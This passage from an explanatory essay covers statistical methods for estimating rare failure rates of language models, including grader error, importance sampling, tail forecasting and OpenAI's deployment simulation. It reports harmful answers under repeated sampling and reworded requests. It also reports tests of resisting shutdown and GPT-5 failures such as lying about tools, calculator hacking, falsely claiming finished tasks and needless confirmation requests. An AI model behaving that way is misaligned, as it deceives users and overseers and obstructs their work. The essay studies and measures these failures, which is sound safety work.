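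In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) examines a further risk, that a grader may judge one model more accurately than another. He summarises a grader's quality as J, its sensitivity plus its specificity minus 1, where specificity is the share of negative cases it classifies correctly. On biology questions, Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 when grading answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for Gemma 3 12B, barely better than guessing. In one comparison, reusing the grader's error rates from one model for the other ranked the wrong model higher, and the confidence interval excluded the true value. When failures are rare, most flags can be false even if J is high. The grader in the example has a J of 0.895, but its false flags outnumber the real ones by more than five to one.

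Grader error can also change a published conclusion. Beyer and colleagues re-examined a comparison of OpenAI's o1 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 313 harmful requests. An automated grader rated 87.5% of o1's answers and 78.9% of Claude's as safe. If the models were equally safe, a difference at least this large would arise by chance with a probability (p-value) of about 0.004. Human graders rated 92% and 90% as safe, with a p-value of about 0.38, so the automated grader had underestimated Claude's safety more than o1's. Beyer and colleagues read the automated grader's counts off a chart, and they did not use a paired test, although both models answered the same requests. They add that larger internal tests still supported the original study's overall conclusion.

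Sometimes a hospital only needs to know whether the failure rate is below a limit. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) gives a hypothesis test for this. With the error rates above, a true failure rate at a limit of 0.2% corresponds to a flagged share of 0.68%. The test compares the observed flagged share with this threshold, after adjusting the threshold for uncertainty in the grader's estimated error rates.

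### Combining human and model labels

*Prediction-powered inference* takes a different route. Testers have the model grade a large sample and people grade a small random one, then use the difference between the two on the small sample to correct the large one. In *Prediction-Powered Inference*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) give the estimator for an average as

R̂ = (share flagged in the large sample) + (average of human label − model label in the small sample),

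where a label is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Suppose the grader flags 0.59% of 100,000 outputs. In a random sample of 2,000, people find 2 failures and the grader flags 12 outputs. The correction is (2 − 12)/2,000 = −0.5%, so the estimate is 0.09%.

The estimator is unbiased no matter how poor the grader is, but it may be imprecise. Its variance is roughly the variance of the disagreements between the human labels and the grader, divided by the number of human labels. With the error rates in the example, disagreements are about five times as common as failures. The standard error is 0.16 percentage points, compared with 0.07 for the 2,000 human labels alone, so using this grader makes the estimate less precise.

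A later version multiplies the grader's contribution by a number λ, where λ = 0 leaves the grader out and λ = 1 gives the original method. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that a suitable λ can guarantee that the estimate's variance is no higher than with human labels alone. Here the best λ is about 0.15, and the 100,000 automated labels reduce the standard error only from 0.071 to 0.066 points, about as much as 300 extra human labels would.

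*PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) shows that survey statisticians have used the same formulas since the 1970s. They also use two-phase designs, in which a quick measurement on a large sample helps to choose the cases for a slower one. In the example, people could use their 2,000 labels on all 590 flagged outputs and a random 1,410 of the others. They would confirm about 90 failures among the flagged outputs, which means the grader catches failures in about 0.09% of all outputs. They would probably find none among the 1,410, but by the rule of three the grader could still be missing failures in up to about 0.2% of unflagged outputs. Missed failures are the hardest part of the rate to measure, because people have to read many safe answers to find one.

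Mozer also warns against applying one overall correction when the grader behaves differently on different groups. If the grader overstates failures by 2 points on emergencies and by half a point on routine questions, a single correction leaves the comparison between them wrong by 1.5 points. Adding more human labels to the overall correction won't reduce that error. Testers have to correct each group's estimate with human labels from that group, which is expensive when there are many groups.

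The choice of method also depends on where the human labels come from. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, prediction-powered inference became biased when the share of correct answers differed between the human-labelled set and the test set, while the Rogan-Gladen correction did not. The correction assumes that the grader has the same sensitivity and false-positive rate in both sets, but Fiedler's biology results show that this can be false. If people label a random sample of the deployment's own outputs, both methods' assumptions are reasonable.

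### Repeated prompts and repeated users

Outputs are often not independent. Ten messages from one patient are usually about the same illness and written in the same style, and a hundred answers to one prompt all have the same input. The correlation ρ measures how alike the outputs in a group are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than outputs from different groups, and 1 if the outputs in each group all fail or all succeed. With groups of m outputs, the variance of the estimated failure rate is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be if the outputs were independent. This factor is called the *design effect*. If 1,000 users send ten messages each and ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, and the 10,000 messages give about as precise an estimate as 5,300 independent ones.

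Testing the same prompts repeatedly can lead testers to underestimate the failure rate. Suppose a model fails 10% of the time on one prompt in a hundred and never fails on the others, so that R is 0.1%. Testers choose 100 prompts at random and collect 100 answers to each. There is a 37% chance that their sample includes none of the vulnerable prompts. They would then see 10,000 safe answers, and the rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.03%, less than a third of the true rate. If they had collected one answer to each of 10,000 different prompts, the chance of seeing no failures would have been less than one in 20,000.

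For N prompts with M answers each, the variance of the estimated failure rate is

σ²/N + E[r(x)(1 − r(x))]/(NM),

where σ² is the variance of the per-input failure probability r(x) across the deployment's inputs. More answers per prompt reduce only the second term. Repeating a prompt is the right way to measure r(x) for that prompt, but to estimate R, testers usually gain more from new prompts.

The *bootstrap* repeatedly resamples the data to see how much the estimate varies. It can account for the groups if it resamples whole users or prompts. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) combines this with a correction for the grader's errors. GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of items from different reviewers of the same scientific paper were similar, and people checked its judgements on 164 pairs. Its sensitivity was 61/70 and its specificity was 91/94. Each of the 10,000 bootstrap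 rounds drew 82 papers with replacement, kept all the pairs from each, drew new values for the grader's error rates and applied the Rogan-Gladen formula. The interval was the middle 95% of the results.

To compare two models, Fiedler likewise recommends resampling each question together with both models' answers. The bootstrap can't help when a test has found no failures, because every resample will also contain none. In the example with 100 prompts, a cautious tester would apply the rule of three to the prompts instead of the answers and conclude that up to 3% of prompts could be vulnerable.

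### Noise outside the interval

A confidence interval accounts for random sampling error within one test. Beyer and colleagues describe many other sources of noise and bias in safety evaluations, including flaws in the test sets. The prompts are often repetitive, short and only in English, and some ask for things that not all developers consider harmful. Researchers also choose subsets in different ways, often without explaining how, so two published scores on the same benchmark may be based on different prompts.

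A measured failure rate can also depend on technical details of the test. Beyer and colleagues ran one automated attack on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with several reasonable set-ups, varying details such as the template that formats the conversation and the model's numerical precision. The attack succeeded on 71% to 85% of requests, and on 47% when they left out the system prompt. With Llama 2 7B, failing to account for one invisible whitespace token reduced the attack's success rate from 91% to 63%. Each figure comes from 100 requests, so chance may explain part of the smaller differences. Ordinary medical questions may also be less sensitive to such details than attacks are. Testers can check whether their results depend on these details by repeating part of the test with another plausible set-up.

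Many evaluations also use *greedy decoding* (temperature zero), although chatbots normally sample their answers. A model can look safe under greedy decoding and still give harmful answers to a significant share of users. Sampling many answers per prompt avoids this problem but gives the grader more chances to make a mistake. With a false-positive rate of 0.5%, a grader that checks 1,000 safe answers to the same question has a 99% chance of flagging at least one. A report that counts the questions with at least one answer flagged as harmful could then include almost every question.

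The choice of grader can affect a measured failure rate as much as the choice of model. Beyer and colleagues compared two widely used automated graders on 5.27 million outputs from 25 models under ten kinds of attack. The two graders' attack success rates differed by up to 25 percentage points for some attacks and 24 for some models. At least one grader must have been wrong, but without human labels for these outputs, the comparison can't show which was closer to the truth.

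Beyer and colleagues also make a case for small tests. Small tests are cheap and are enough when the difference between two models is large, and a well-chosen set of 100 questions closely approximated the results of a general-knowledge test with more than 15,000. This is a good argument for research on attacks that succeed half the time, but it is much weaker for failures that occur once in a thousand answers. Their advice to check a grader by hand on about 100 examples is also much weaker for such rare failures, because a grader that wrongly flags none of 100 safe outputs could still have a false-positive rate as high as 3%, thirty times a failure rate of 0.1%.

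## Asking the same question thousands of times

Testers usually learn more about a deployment's failure rate from new prompts than from repeated ones, but they can measure r(x), the failure probability of one fixed input, only by repeating that input. This probability matters when many people ask the same question. If 5,000 patients ask what to do about a missed tablet and r(x) is one in a thousand, about five of them will get a bad answer, but a tester who asks once will almost certainly get a good one.

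### From one answer to 10,000

Angell and colleagues took 313 harmful requests from the public benchmark StrongREJECT and gave each one to five open models. They first collected a single answer by greedy decoding, then 10,000 answers sampled at temperature 1. None of the requests used a jailbreak. A grader model trained for the benchmark scored every answer from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and they counted a score of 0.75 or more as a failure.

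| Model | Requests with a failure, one greedy answer | Requests with at least one failure, 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to only five of the 313 requests when it answered each one once, but it gave at least one harmful answer to almost three quarters of them when it answered each one 10,000 times. It failed on fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B when there were few answers per request, but on more when there were over 1,000.

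The right-hand column counts a request if at least one of its 10,000 answers was harmful, so it is not a failure rate. Suppose each of model A's answers has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful, whatever the request, while model B gives harmful answers half the time on 1% of requests and never on the others. After 10,000 answers to each request, A will have failed at least once on about 63% of requests and B on 1%, but A's failure rate is 0.01% and B's is 0.5%, fifty times higher. Someone who wants harmful instructions can regenerate the answer until the model complies, so the right-hand column is the relevant measure for that user. A patient normally asks once and acts on the answer, so r(x) matters more for the patient.

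False flags can also inflate the right-hand column. If the grader wrongly flagged about one in every 7,400 safe answers at random, a model that never failed would still get a figure of 74%. The grader can't have made random errors at that rate on every model, because it flagged at least one answer on only 17.9% of requests for Olmo-3-7B. If its errors fell evenly across requests, it wrongly flagged fewer than about one in 50,000 of that model's answers. But a grader can be less accurate on one model than on another, as in Fiedler's tests, so false flags may account for some of the 74%. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that their grader is a possible source of error. The percentages also don't apply to a chatbot that patients use, because the five models are far smaller than the leading commercial chatbots and each answered a single message with no prior conversation.

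### Reporting the whole spread of answers

Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024) had earlier found the same pattern on three older models, Phi-1.5, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*. They sampled 1,024 answers to each of 100 harmful requests, and on all three models the sampled answers were more toxic on average than the greedy ones. They also tested a model that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. Its greedy answers suggested that it had forgotten them, but for 38% of the questions the upper bound on the chance of a correct answer was above 10%.

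Scholten and colleagues propose four measures for a fixed input, each of which holds with a chosen confidence of 1 − α. For yes-or-no failures, they use the upper Clopper-Pearson limit on r(x), the same kind of binomial limit as in the previous section. When the grader gives a score between 0 and 1, where higher is worse, they bound the probability that an answer scores above some threshold t:

P(score > t) ≤ 1 − Fₙ(t) + √(ln(1/α) / 2n).

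Here Fₙ(t) is the share of the n sampled answers that score t or less. The bound needs no assumption about how the scores are distributed, but it is loose for rare failures. With 1,024 answers and 95% confidence, the last term is about 3.8 percentage points, so the bound is about 3.8% even if every answer is perfect. If each answer is instead marked only as safe or unsafe, and all 1,024 are safe, the limit is about 0.3%. A tester looking for rare dangerous advice therefore does better to define failure in advance and count the failures.

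The other two measures bound the average score and the standard deviation of the scores. For use during development, the paper suggests a simpler number, the average plus a multiple of the standard deviation, and its experiments use a multiple of two. Suppose one medical question always gets a slightly flawed answer that scores 0.1, while another gets a perfect answer, scoring 0, 90% of the time and a dangerous answer, scoring 1, the other 10%. Both average 0.1, but their standard deviations are 0 and 0.3. Their combined scores are therefore 0.1 and 0.7, which makes the second question a much higher priority to fix.

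### What counts as a failure

The choice of criterion can matter more than the number of repetitions. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) adapts a method from electronics, where engineers raise the temperature or voltage to make weak components fail sooner. For language models, the stress comes from repetition and a higher sampling temperature. Broadwater gave four models 90 prompts, up to 100 times each, from AIR-BENCH, a safety benchmark whose categories come from regulations and company policies.

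Two of the models looked almost equally safe in a short test with three answers per prompt. Gemma 3N E4B scored 0.978 out of 1 and GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.989. With 100 answers per prompt, Gemma failed 19.5% of the time and GPT-OSS 7.8%. Broadwater concludes that shallow testing hides differences in reliability, but repetition alone can't have caused the gap between the two tests. Both used the same prompts at temperature zero, and collecting more answers makes an average more precise but doesn't systematically raise or lower it.

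Part of the gap comes from scoring. The short test gave half a point to an answer that neither refused nor gave plainly harmful help, while the long test counted it as a full failure. But even when the long test's answers are scored like the short test's, Gemma gets only about 0.88 and GPT-OSS about 0.92. Chance is unlikely to explain the remaining gap, so the two tests probably differed in some other way, perhaps in how the grader applied its instructions.

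The long test is more useful for showing how much a comparison depends on the definition of failure. Broadwater calculated the results under three definitions.

| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS-20B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers only | 5.4% | 1.3% | 4.3 |
| Also answers without a clear refusal | 19.5% | 1.7% | 11.4 |
| Also incoherent answers | 19.5% | 7.8% | 2.5 |

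Gemma is worse in every row, but the gap varies more than fourfold. The result in the middle row also depends on a strict grading rule. The grader, GPT-4o mini, passed an answer to a harmful request only if it explicitly refused, so it failed replies that steered the user towards something legitimate without saying no. A medical test that fails every answer without a disclaimer is too strict in the same way. Broadwater checked 100 of the 72,620 graded outputs by hand and recommends a further check of the borderline cases, because they strongly affect the failure rate.

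A higher temperature did not reliably make the models less safe. Three of the four had roughly the same failure rate at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 0.8. GPT-OSS failed about 8% of the time at 0 and 3% at 0.8, possibly because most of its failures at 0 were incoherent text. Broadwater also found that estimates stabilized after 20 to 50 answers per prompt, and put the cost of generating and grading 50 answers to each of 225 prompts at about 95 cents per model. That is good value for measuring failure rates of several per cent, but if a failure occurs once in 10,000 answers, there is a 99.5% chance that 50 answers won't include it.

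### Measuring rare failures with fewer answers

Collecting 10,000 answers to each of 313 requests means more than three million answers per model, but a one-in-a-million failure on a particular request will probably still not appear. Angell and colleagues need fewer answers because they use *importance sampling*. They draw answers from a less safe variant of the model, which fails much more often, and weight each failure to correct for how unlikely the real model was to write it.

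Let p(y | x) be the real model's probability of giving answer y to input x, let q(y | x) be the variant's, and let h(y) be 1 if y is a failure and 0 otherwise. Then

r(x) = Σ p(y | x) h(y) = Σ q(y | x) · [p(y | x) / q(y | x)] · h(y),

summed over all possible answers. The second sum is an average over the variant's answers, so testers can draw k of them and compute

r̂(x) = (1/k) Σ [p(yᵢ | x) / q(yᵢ | x)] h(yᵢ).

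Suppose the real model fails once in 10,000 answers and the variant fails half the time. A thousand answers from the real model would have about a 10% chance of containing a failure. A thousand answers from the variant would contain about 500 failures, with an average weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. The estimate is then 500 × 0.0002 / 1,000 = 0.0001, which matches the real model's failure rate.

The estimate is correct on average if the variant can produce every failure that the real model can. It is more precise when the variant's answers closely match the real model's failures. An ideal variant would produce only those failures, in the same proportions, so every weight would equal r(x) and one answer would be enough. Nobody can build that variant without already knowing r(x), so Angell and colleagues use a tenth of the requests to choose the closest match from a set of candidates. The most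 unsafe candidate isn't necessarily the best, because many of its failures may be ones the real model would almost never produce.

A poor match can go unnoticed. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem under-coverage, meaning that the variant rarely produces some of the failures that matter. In an invented medical case, the real model gives a wrong dose in one answer in 20,000 and misses an emergency equally often, so r(x) is one in 10,000. The variant gives wrong doses half the time but misses an emergency only once in 100,000 answers. About 99% of samples of 1,000 variant answers will contain no missed emergency, and their estimates will be about half the true value. In the remaining 1%, one missed emergency with a weight of 5 makes the estimate about fifty times too high. The average over many repetitions is right, but a tester who runs the method once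 will most likely get an estimate that looks stable and leaves out the missed emergencies.

On the harmful requests, 1,000 answers from the variant generally gave about the same estimate as 10,000 from the real model. Angell and colleagues report an overall saving of 10 to 20 times and say that 500 answers can be enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000. But the comparison left out requests on which the real model never failed in 10,000 answers, and the real model's estimate is imprecise when it is based on only a few failures. The method also produces much smaller probabilities, some below one in a billion, which have not been checked against the real model's answers.

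They also tried the method on harmless questions, which are closer to what a patient would ask. They used 20 leading questions for each of two faults, telling users what they want to hear and inventing facts. One question was about the habits of an animal that doesn't exist. On Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, importance sampling was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was greatest for telling users what they want to hear, the rarer fault. So the technique isn't limited to malicious requests. But Angell and colleagues chose leading questions because typical harmless prompts caused either fault too rarely for them to check their estimates. Failure rates on the leading questions are therefore a poor guide to the rates in ordinary use.

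A hospital that rents a commercial model usually can't use this method, because building the variant requires access to the model's internal parameters. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model instead. They pause the answers partway through and shift sampling towards the beginnings that seem most likely to end in failure. If the software makes four copies of a beginning, each copy carries a quarter of the original's weight, so the extra copies don't inflate the estimate. They report better efficiency than ordinary sampling on both small and large models. The tester still needs a way to recognise which beginnings are likely to lead to failure, which may be hard when the danger lies in something the answer leaves out.

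Conversations are harder still. Angell and colleagues give a formula for them but did not test it. A conversation's weight is the product of the weights of the model's replies, so ten replies with a weight of 2 each give a weight of 1,024, and a few conversations can dominate the estimate. Evaluators also have to simulate how a worried person would respond to each reply. Models that reason at length before answering add a similar difficulty, because the weight has to cover the reasoning as well as the answer.

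### Rewording a request

Each of these estimates applies to one exact wording of a request. To see whether they hold for other wordings, Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, write 25 ordinary rewordings of each request, none meant to get around the models' safety training. Grok-3 refused to reword four of the 313 requests, which left 309 requests and 7,725 rewordings. The estimated probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, the estimate was 5 in a trillion for the original and 0.15% for the worst rewording. The first estimate is far too small for the researchers to verify, though ordinary sampling can easily check the second.

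They ran such a check on 100 requests, taking 100 new answers from the real models for the original wording and for the rewording with the highest estimate.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, original wording | Requests with a harmful answer, worst rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 64% |

Because the answers were new, the increase can't be due to chance errors in the earlier estimates. But it is the effect of the worst of 25 rewordings, and a typical one would have had a smaller effect. Some rewordings changed the request slightly. In one printed example, the user no longer admits to wanting to trick someone, which may make the request look more innocent. Angell and colleagues judged the rewordings to be generally equivalent in meaning, and different people asking for the same thing would probably vary their requests in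 similar small ways.

A tester who repeats one safe wording thousands of times can therefore miss the failures that other wordings cause, as with the vulnerable prompts in the previous section. All of this evidence comes from harmful requests, where a small change of wording may decide whether the model refuses. Safety usually doesn't depend on a refusal when a patient asks about a tablet, so testers need separate experiments to measure how wording affects the answer.

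The estimates for individual queries can also predict the worst query in a larger set. If F(τ) is the share of queries with a failure probability of τ or less, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ.

If one query in 1,000 exceeds the threshold, the chance that at least one of 2,000 new queries will is about 86%. Angell and colleagues estimated F from 30% of the rewordings and accurately predicted the worst cases in the other 70%. However, they divided the rewordings at random, so most of the "unseen" queries would have been similar to ones in the first group. Also, for any threshold above the highest probability in the test, F(τ) is 1, so the formula predicts zero risk however many people use the model.

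### Forecasting beyond the test

To predict failures worse than any in the test, testers have to assume something about the shape of the distribution's upper tail. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, take that assumption from extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a flood larger than any on record. They convert each query's failure probability p into a score,

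ψ = −log(−log p).

The score rises with p and has no upper limit, so a forecast can extend upwards indefinitely and still convert back to a probability below 1. If S(ψ) is the share of queries with a score above ψ, the theory suggests that for many distributions log S(ψ) is close to a straight line at the top end:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b, with a negative.

They fit a and b by least squares to the ten highest scores in the test. They then set S to 1/n and solve for the score that only one query in n should exceed, which is −(log n + b)/a, and convert that score back to a probability.

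In an invented example with 900 test queries, the ten highest scores lie exactly on such a line. One query in 90 has a failure probability of at least one in a million, and the worst has a probability of one in 10,000.

| Share of queries | Failure probability they reach or exceed | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 90 | 0.0001% | Test |
| 1 in 900 | 0.01% | Test |
| 1 in 9,000 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 1 in 90,000 | 1.7% | Forecast |

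Each time the number of queries grows tenfold, the logarithm of the failure probability on the worst query shrinks by a third. If a model fails once in 10,000 answers on its worst test query, it should therefore fail about once in 60 answers on the worst query in a deployment of 90,000 queries.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on misuse. A version of Claude wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances, and they used small random sets of these queries to forecast the worst query in larger sets. When they extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all combinations of test size and deployment size, 72% were that close. The average error was much larger, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were very wrong. A simpler method, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores (a log-normal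 model of −log p), was off by a factor of about 250 on average.

Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they can lead a company to release an unsafe model, whereas overestimates mostly waste time and money. The tail method underestimated the worst query in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal baseline. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a family of scoring rules that account for the greater harm of underestimates when comparing estimation methods, for probabilities as low as one in a billion.

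Most of these results measure the probability that a model would produce one particular harmful sentence, which Jones and colleagues calculated to avoid repeated sampling. An answer with the same information in different words didn't count. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled 100 to 500 answers to each of 10,000 queries and searched them for a keyword. The forecasts were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average, but they extrapolated less far, to at most 10,000 queries. In cases where the worst query in the larger set failed more than half the time but none in the smaller set did, the forecasts predicted this correctly 75% of the time. Searching for a keyword is still a crude way to grade answers, since it doesn't distinguish correct instructions from useless ones.

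Another of their experiments is closer to the case of a model used in many deployments. They had a model write about 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales, education and medicine, then gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about actions such as resisting a shutdown. They tried to predict how badly it would behave under the worst system prompt from a small sample of the prompts. On individual questions, the tail method was off by 5 percentage points on average and the log-normal baseline by 12. In principle, a developer could use this method to forecast how badly its model might behave in some company's product, though multiple-choice answers may not reflect what the model would do in open conversation.

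All the forecasts assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues suggest drawing test queries from past use or from a small trial release, and warn that attackers adapt and that people find new uses as models improve. Even a representative test can still miss rare queries on which the model often fails. Suppose one message in 10,000 asks about a medicine dose for a newborn, and the model fails on 30% of those messages and almost never on others. A random test of 900 messages has a 91% chance of containing no newborn-dose messages, in which case the line would be fitted only to messages on which the model almost never fails. A deployment of 90,000 messages would include about nine of them.

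## Replaying real conversations with a new model

The most direct way to get test queries that resemble real use is to take them from past conversations. In OpenAI's *Deployment Simulation* method, researchers take conversations that people had with an older model, remove the last reply and have a new, unreleased model write another one. If the conversations are a random sample of real use, the share of bad replies directly estimates the new model's failure rate R. Researchers don't have to write test questions or guess how often each kind of question comes up.

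### From production evaluations to forecasts

The approach is to keep the history fixed, change the system and ask what would have happened. This idea is older than chatbots. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2013 study by Bottou and colleagues, which used online advertising to show how to reason about a change to a running system.

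OpenAI's own version dates from 2025. That December, Williams, Raymond and Carroll published the post *Sidestepping evaluation awareness and anticipating misalignment with production evaluations* ("production" is the industry's word for real use). The 2026 paper takes its categories of misaligned behaviour from that post, with slight refinements. OpenAI began to report tests on representative conversations in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. It tested GPT-5.2 Thinking for deceptive behaviour in this way and GPT-5.4 Thinking for disallowed content such as harassment. In April 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* still called the method experimental and warned of "sometimes significant biases" in its estimates. The full description and the main tests followed in June.

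### The five steps

1. The testers choose user messages at random from a recent deployment of the older model. They keep the conversation prefix that ends with each chosen message and delete everything after it.
2. The new model, called the candidate, writes one reply to each prefix under conditions as close as possible to real use.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
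4. The testers add any new kinds to their list and fix the grader's instructions for each one. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast.
5. After release, the testers run the same graders on the new model's real conversations. They check whether the list missed an important kind of failure, whether each rate rose or fell as forecast, and how close the forecast rate was to the real one.

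In terms of the formula for R, the first step draws inputs from the older deployment's p(x), and the second collects one answer to each. This avoids the problem of repeated prompts, since every answer comes from a different conversation or at least a different message. The fifth step is unusual in safety testing because it involves a forecast that later events can contradict, such as 16 failures per 100,000 replies. A benchmark score can't be checked this way because it doesn't estimate how often users will encounter a failure.

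### The forecasts and the real rates

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, after software had removed identifying information. The study covered four models in the GPT-5 series, all versions that reason at length before answering. The researchers made forecasts for three of them, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, but only the GPT-5.4 forecasts without knowing the outcome.

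The study tracked 20 categories of failure. Eleven concern content, such as hate, help with violent crime, unsafe replies about self-harm, and replies that reinforce a user's delusions. The other nine mostly concern honesty and effort, such as inventing facts, hiding uncertainty or falsely claiming to have finished a task. None of the 20 measures whether medical advice is correct or whether the model recognises an emergency, so the study provides evidence about the method but not about rates of medical error.

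OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) compares each forecast with the real rate by dividing the larger by the smaller. If the real rate is 10 per 100,000, forecasts of 15 and 6.7 are both off by a factor of 1.5. The median error across all the forecasts was also a factor of 1.5. The forecasts and the real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The correlation is high partly because the rates ranged widely, from about one per 100,000 to several hundred, so even a method that could only tell common failures from rare ones would get a high correlation.

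Predicting which failures will become more common with a new model is a harder test of the method. Williams and colleagues compared it with OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a set of real conversations chosen because earlier models had misbehaved in them. For content categories whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between one model and the next, simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 for Challenging Prompts.

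The evidence is thinner than the headline percentages of 92% and 54% suggest. The 13 cases come from three releases, and only four of the cases are from the GPT-5.4 study. Three of the difficult prompts' six misses were on extremism. No model failed any of the extremism prompts, so that set could never show a change, and the researchers counted each tie as a miss. Without the extremism cases, simulation was right in 9 out of 10 cases and the difficult prompts in 7 out of 10. Across all 13 cases, the difficult prompts never got a direction right that simulation got wrong. Over all 27 changes, large and small, simulation was right 20 times and the difficult prompts 16 times.

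The two kinds of test also give very different rates. GPT-5.2 produced disallowed harassment in reply to 19% of the difficult prompts on that subject, but in only 0.056% of its replies in real use, about 340 times lower. To forecast real rates from the difficult prompts, the researchers had to fit a line through the results of three earlier models for each category.

### Where the forecasts failed

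The simplest forecast is that the new model will fail as often as the last one. Williams and colleagues preregistered the prediction that simulation would beat this forecast. They scored each forecast by the probability it assigned to the number of failures they later counted. Simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, and a one-sided test gave a p-value of 0.66. The study therefore does not support the claim that simulation is more accurate overall than reusing the last model's rates.

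The table shows some of the GPT-5.4 results, as failures per 100,000 replies.

| Category | Last model's real rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
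| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Mental health | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |

The rate of lying about tools more than tripled, and simulation predicted almost exactly that increase, but two large errors outweighed this success. In *calculator hacking*, a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The forecast for this was too low by a factor of 21, and the researchers say that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form. The forecast for fabricated facts was too low by a factor of 2.5, which mattered a lot because the failure is so common.

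The last three rows are the closest to health, and in all three the previous model's rate was a slightly better forecast than the simulation's. The simulation predicted small falls in the rates for emotional reliance and mental health, but both rose. Its forecasts were too low in eight of the 11 content categories, and underestimating is the more dangerous error for a company deciding whether to release a model.

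Simulation did better in categories where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Its estimate was closer than the last model's rate in 8 of those 11 cases, compared with 3 of 9 in the more stable categories. Williams and colleagues reason that large changes matter most for a release decision, and that a fixed bias in their set-up distorts the estimates most where little else is changing. Both points are reasonable, but nobody knows before release which categories will change. Using the last model's rate also amounts to forecasting no change, which is bound to do badly on cases picked because they changed.

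How far the forecasts can be trusted depends partly on when they were made. The researchers registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. After the release they made the simulation more realistic and registered a new set on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. They later corrected two mistakes in the figures they were comparing against, one of which was a rate of fabricated facts entered as 74 instead of 267.7. Both corrections made the simulation look worse.

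| Forecasts | Against the last model's rate | Against difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | p = 0.64 | p = 0.13 |
| 20 April, after release, outcomes unseen | p = 0.20 | p = 0.006 |
| Final, corrected after outcomes seen | p = 0.66 | p = 0.047 |

The only forecasts made entirely before release did not clearly beat either alternative. The p-value for the final result against difficult prompts is just below the usual threshold of 0.05, but Williams and colleagues say this result should not count as confirmation because they made the last correction after seeing the outcomes. To their credit, they published all three rows, since the middle row alone would make the method look much better.

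### Finding failures nobody had listed

Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues later ran their audit on a simulated release of that model and it found the behaviour, so the audit would have caught it in time. Calculator hacking was the only significant new kind of misalignment they knew of in ChatGPT over the period. They acknowledge that one success, on a fairly common behaviour they already knew about, is limited evidence that the audit would catch the next new kind.

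For GPT-5.4, the audit of about 700,000 real conversations found no new misbehaviour. To estimate how common a missed behaviour could be, the researchers assumed that the audit always notices a new behaviour that appears at least ten times. A behaviour with a rate of 0.00286%, or about 1 in 35,000, would appear 20 times on average, and the chance of it appearing fewer than ten times is about 0.5%. If the assumption holds, the model probably had no new misbehaviour more common than that. The assumption is hard to test because an auditor can't count the behaviours it overlooked.

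### Environment error and prefix error

A forecast can be wrong because the simulation differs from real use, which the researchers call *environment error*, or because people send the new model different messages, which they call *prefix error*. To separate the two, the researchers reran the simulation after release, replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The model and the messages were then the same as in real use, so any remaining difference from real use had to come from the environment or from chance. The difference between the results from the older conversations and those from the new ones gave the prefix error.

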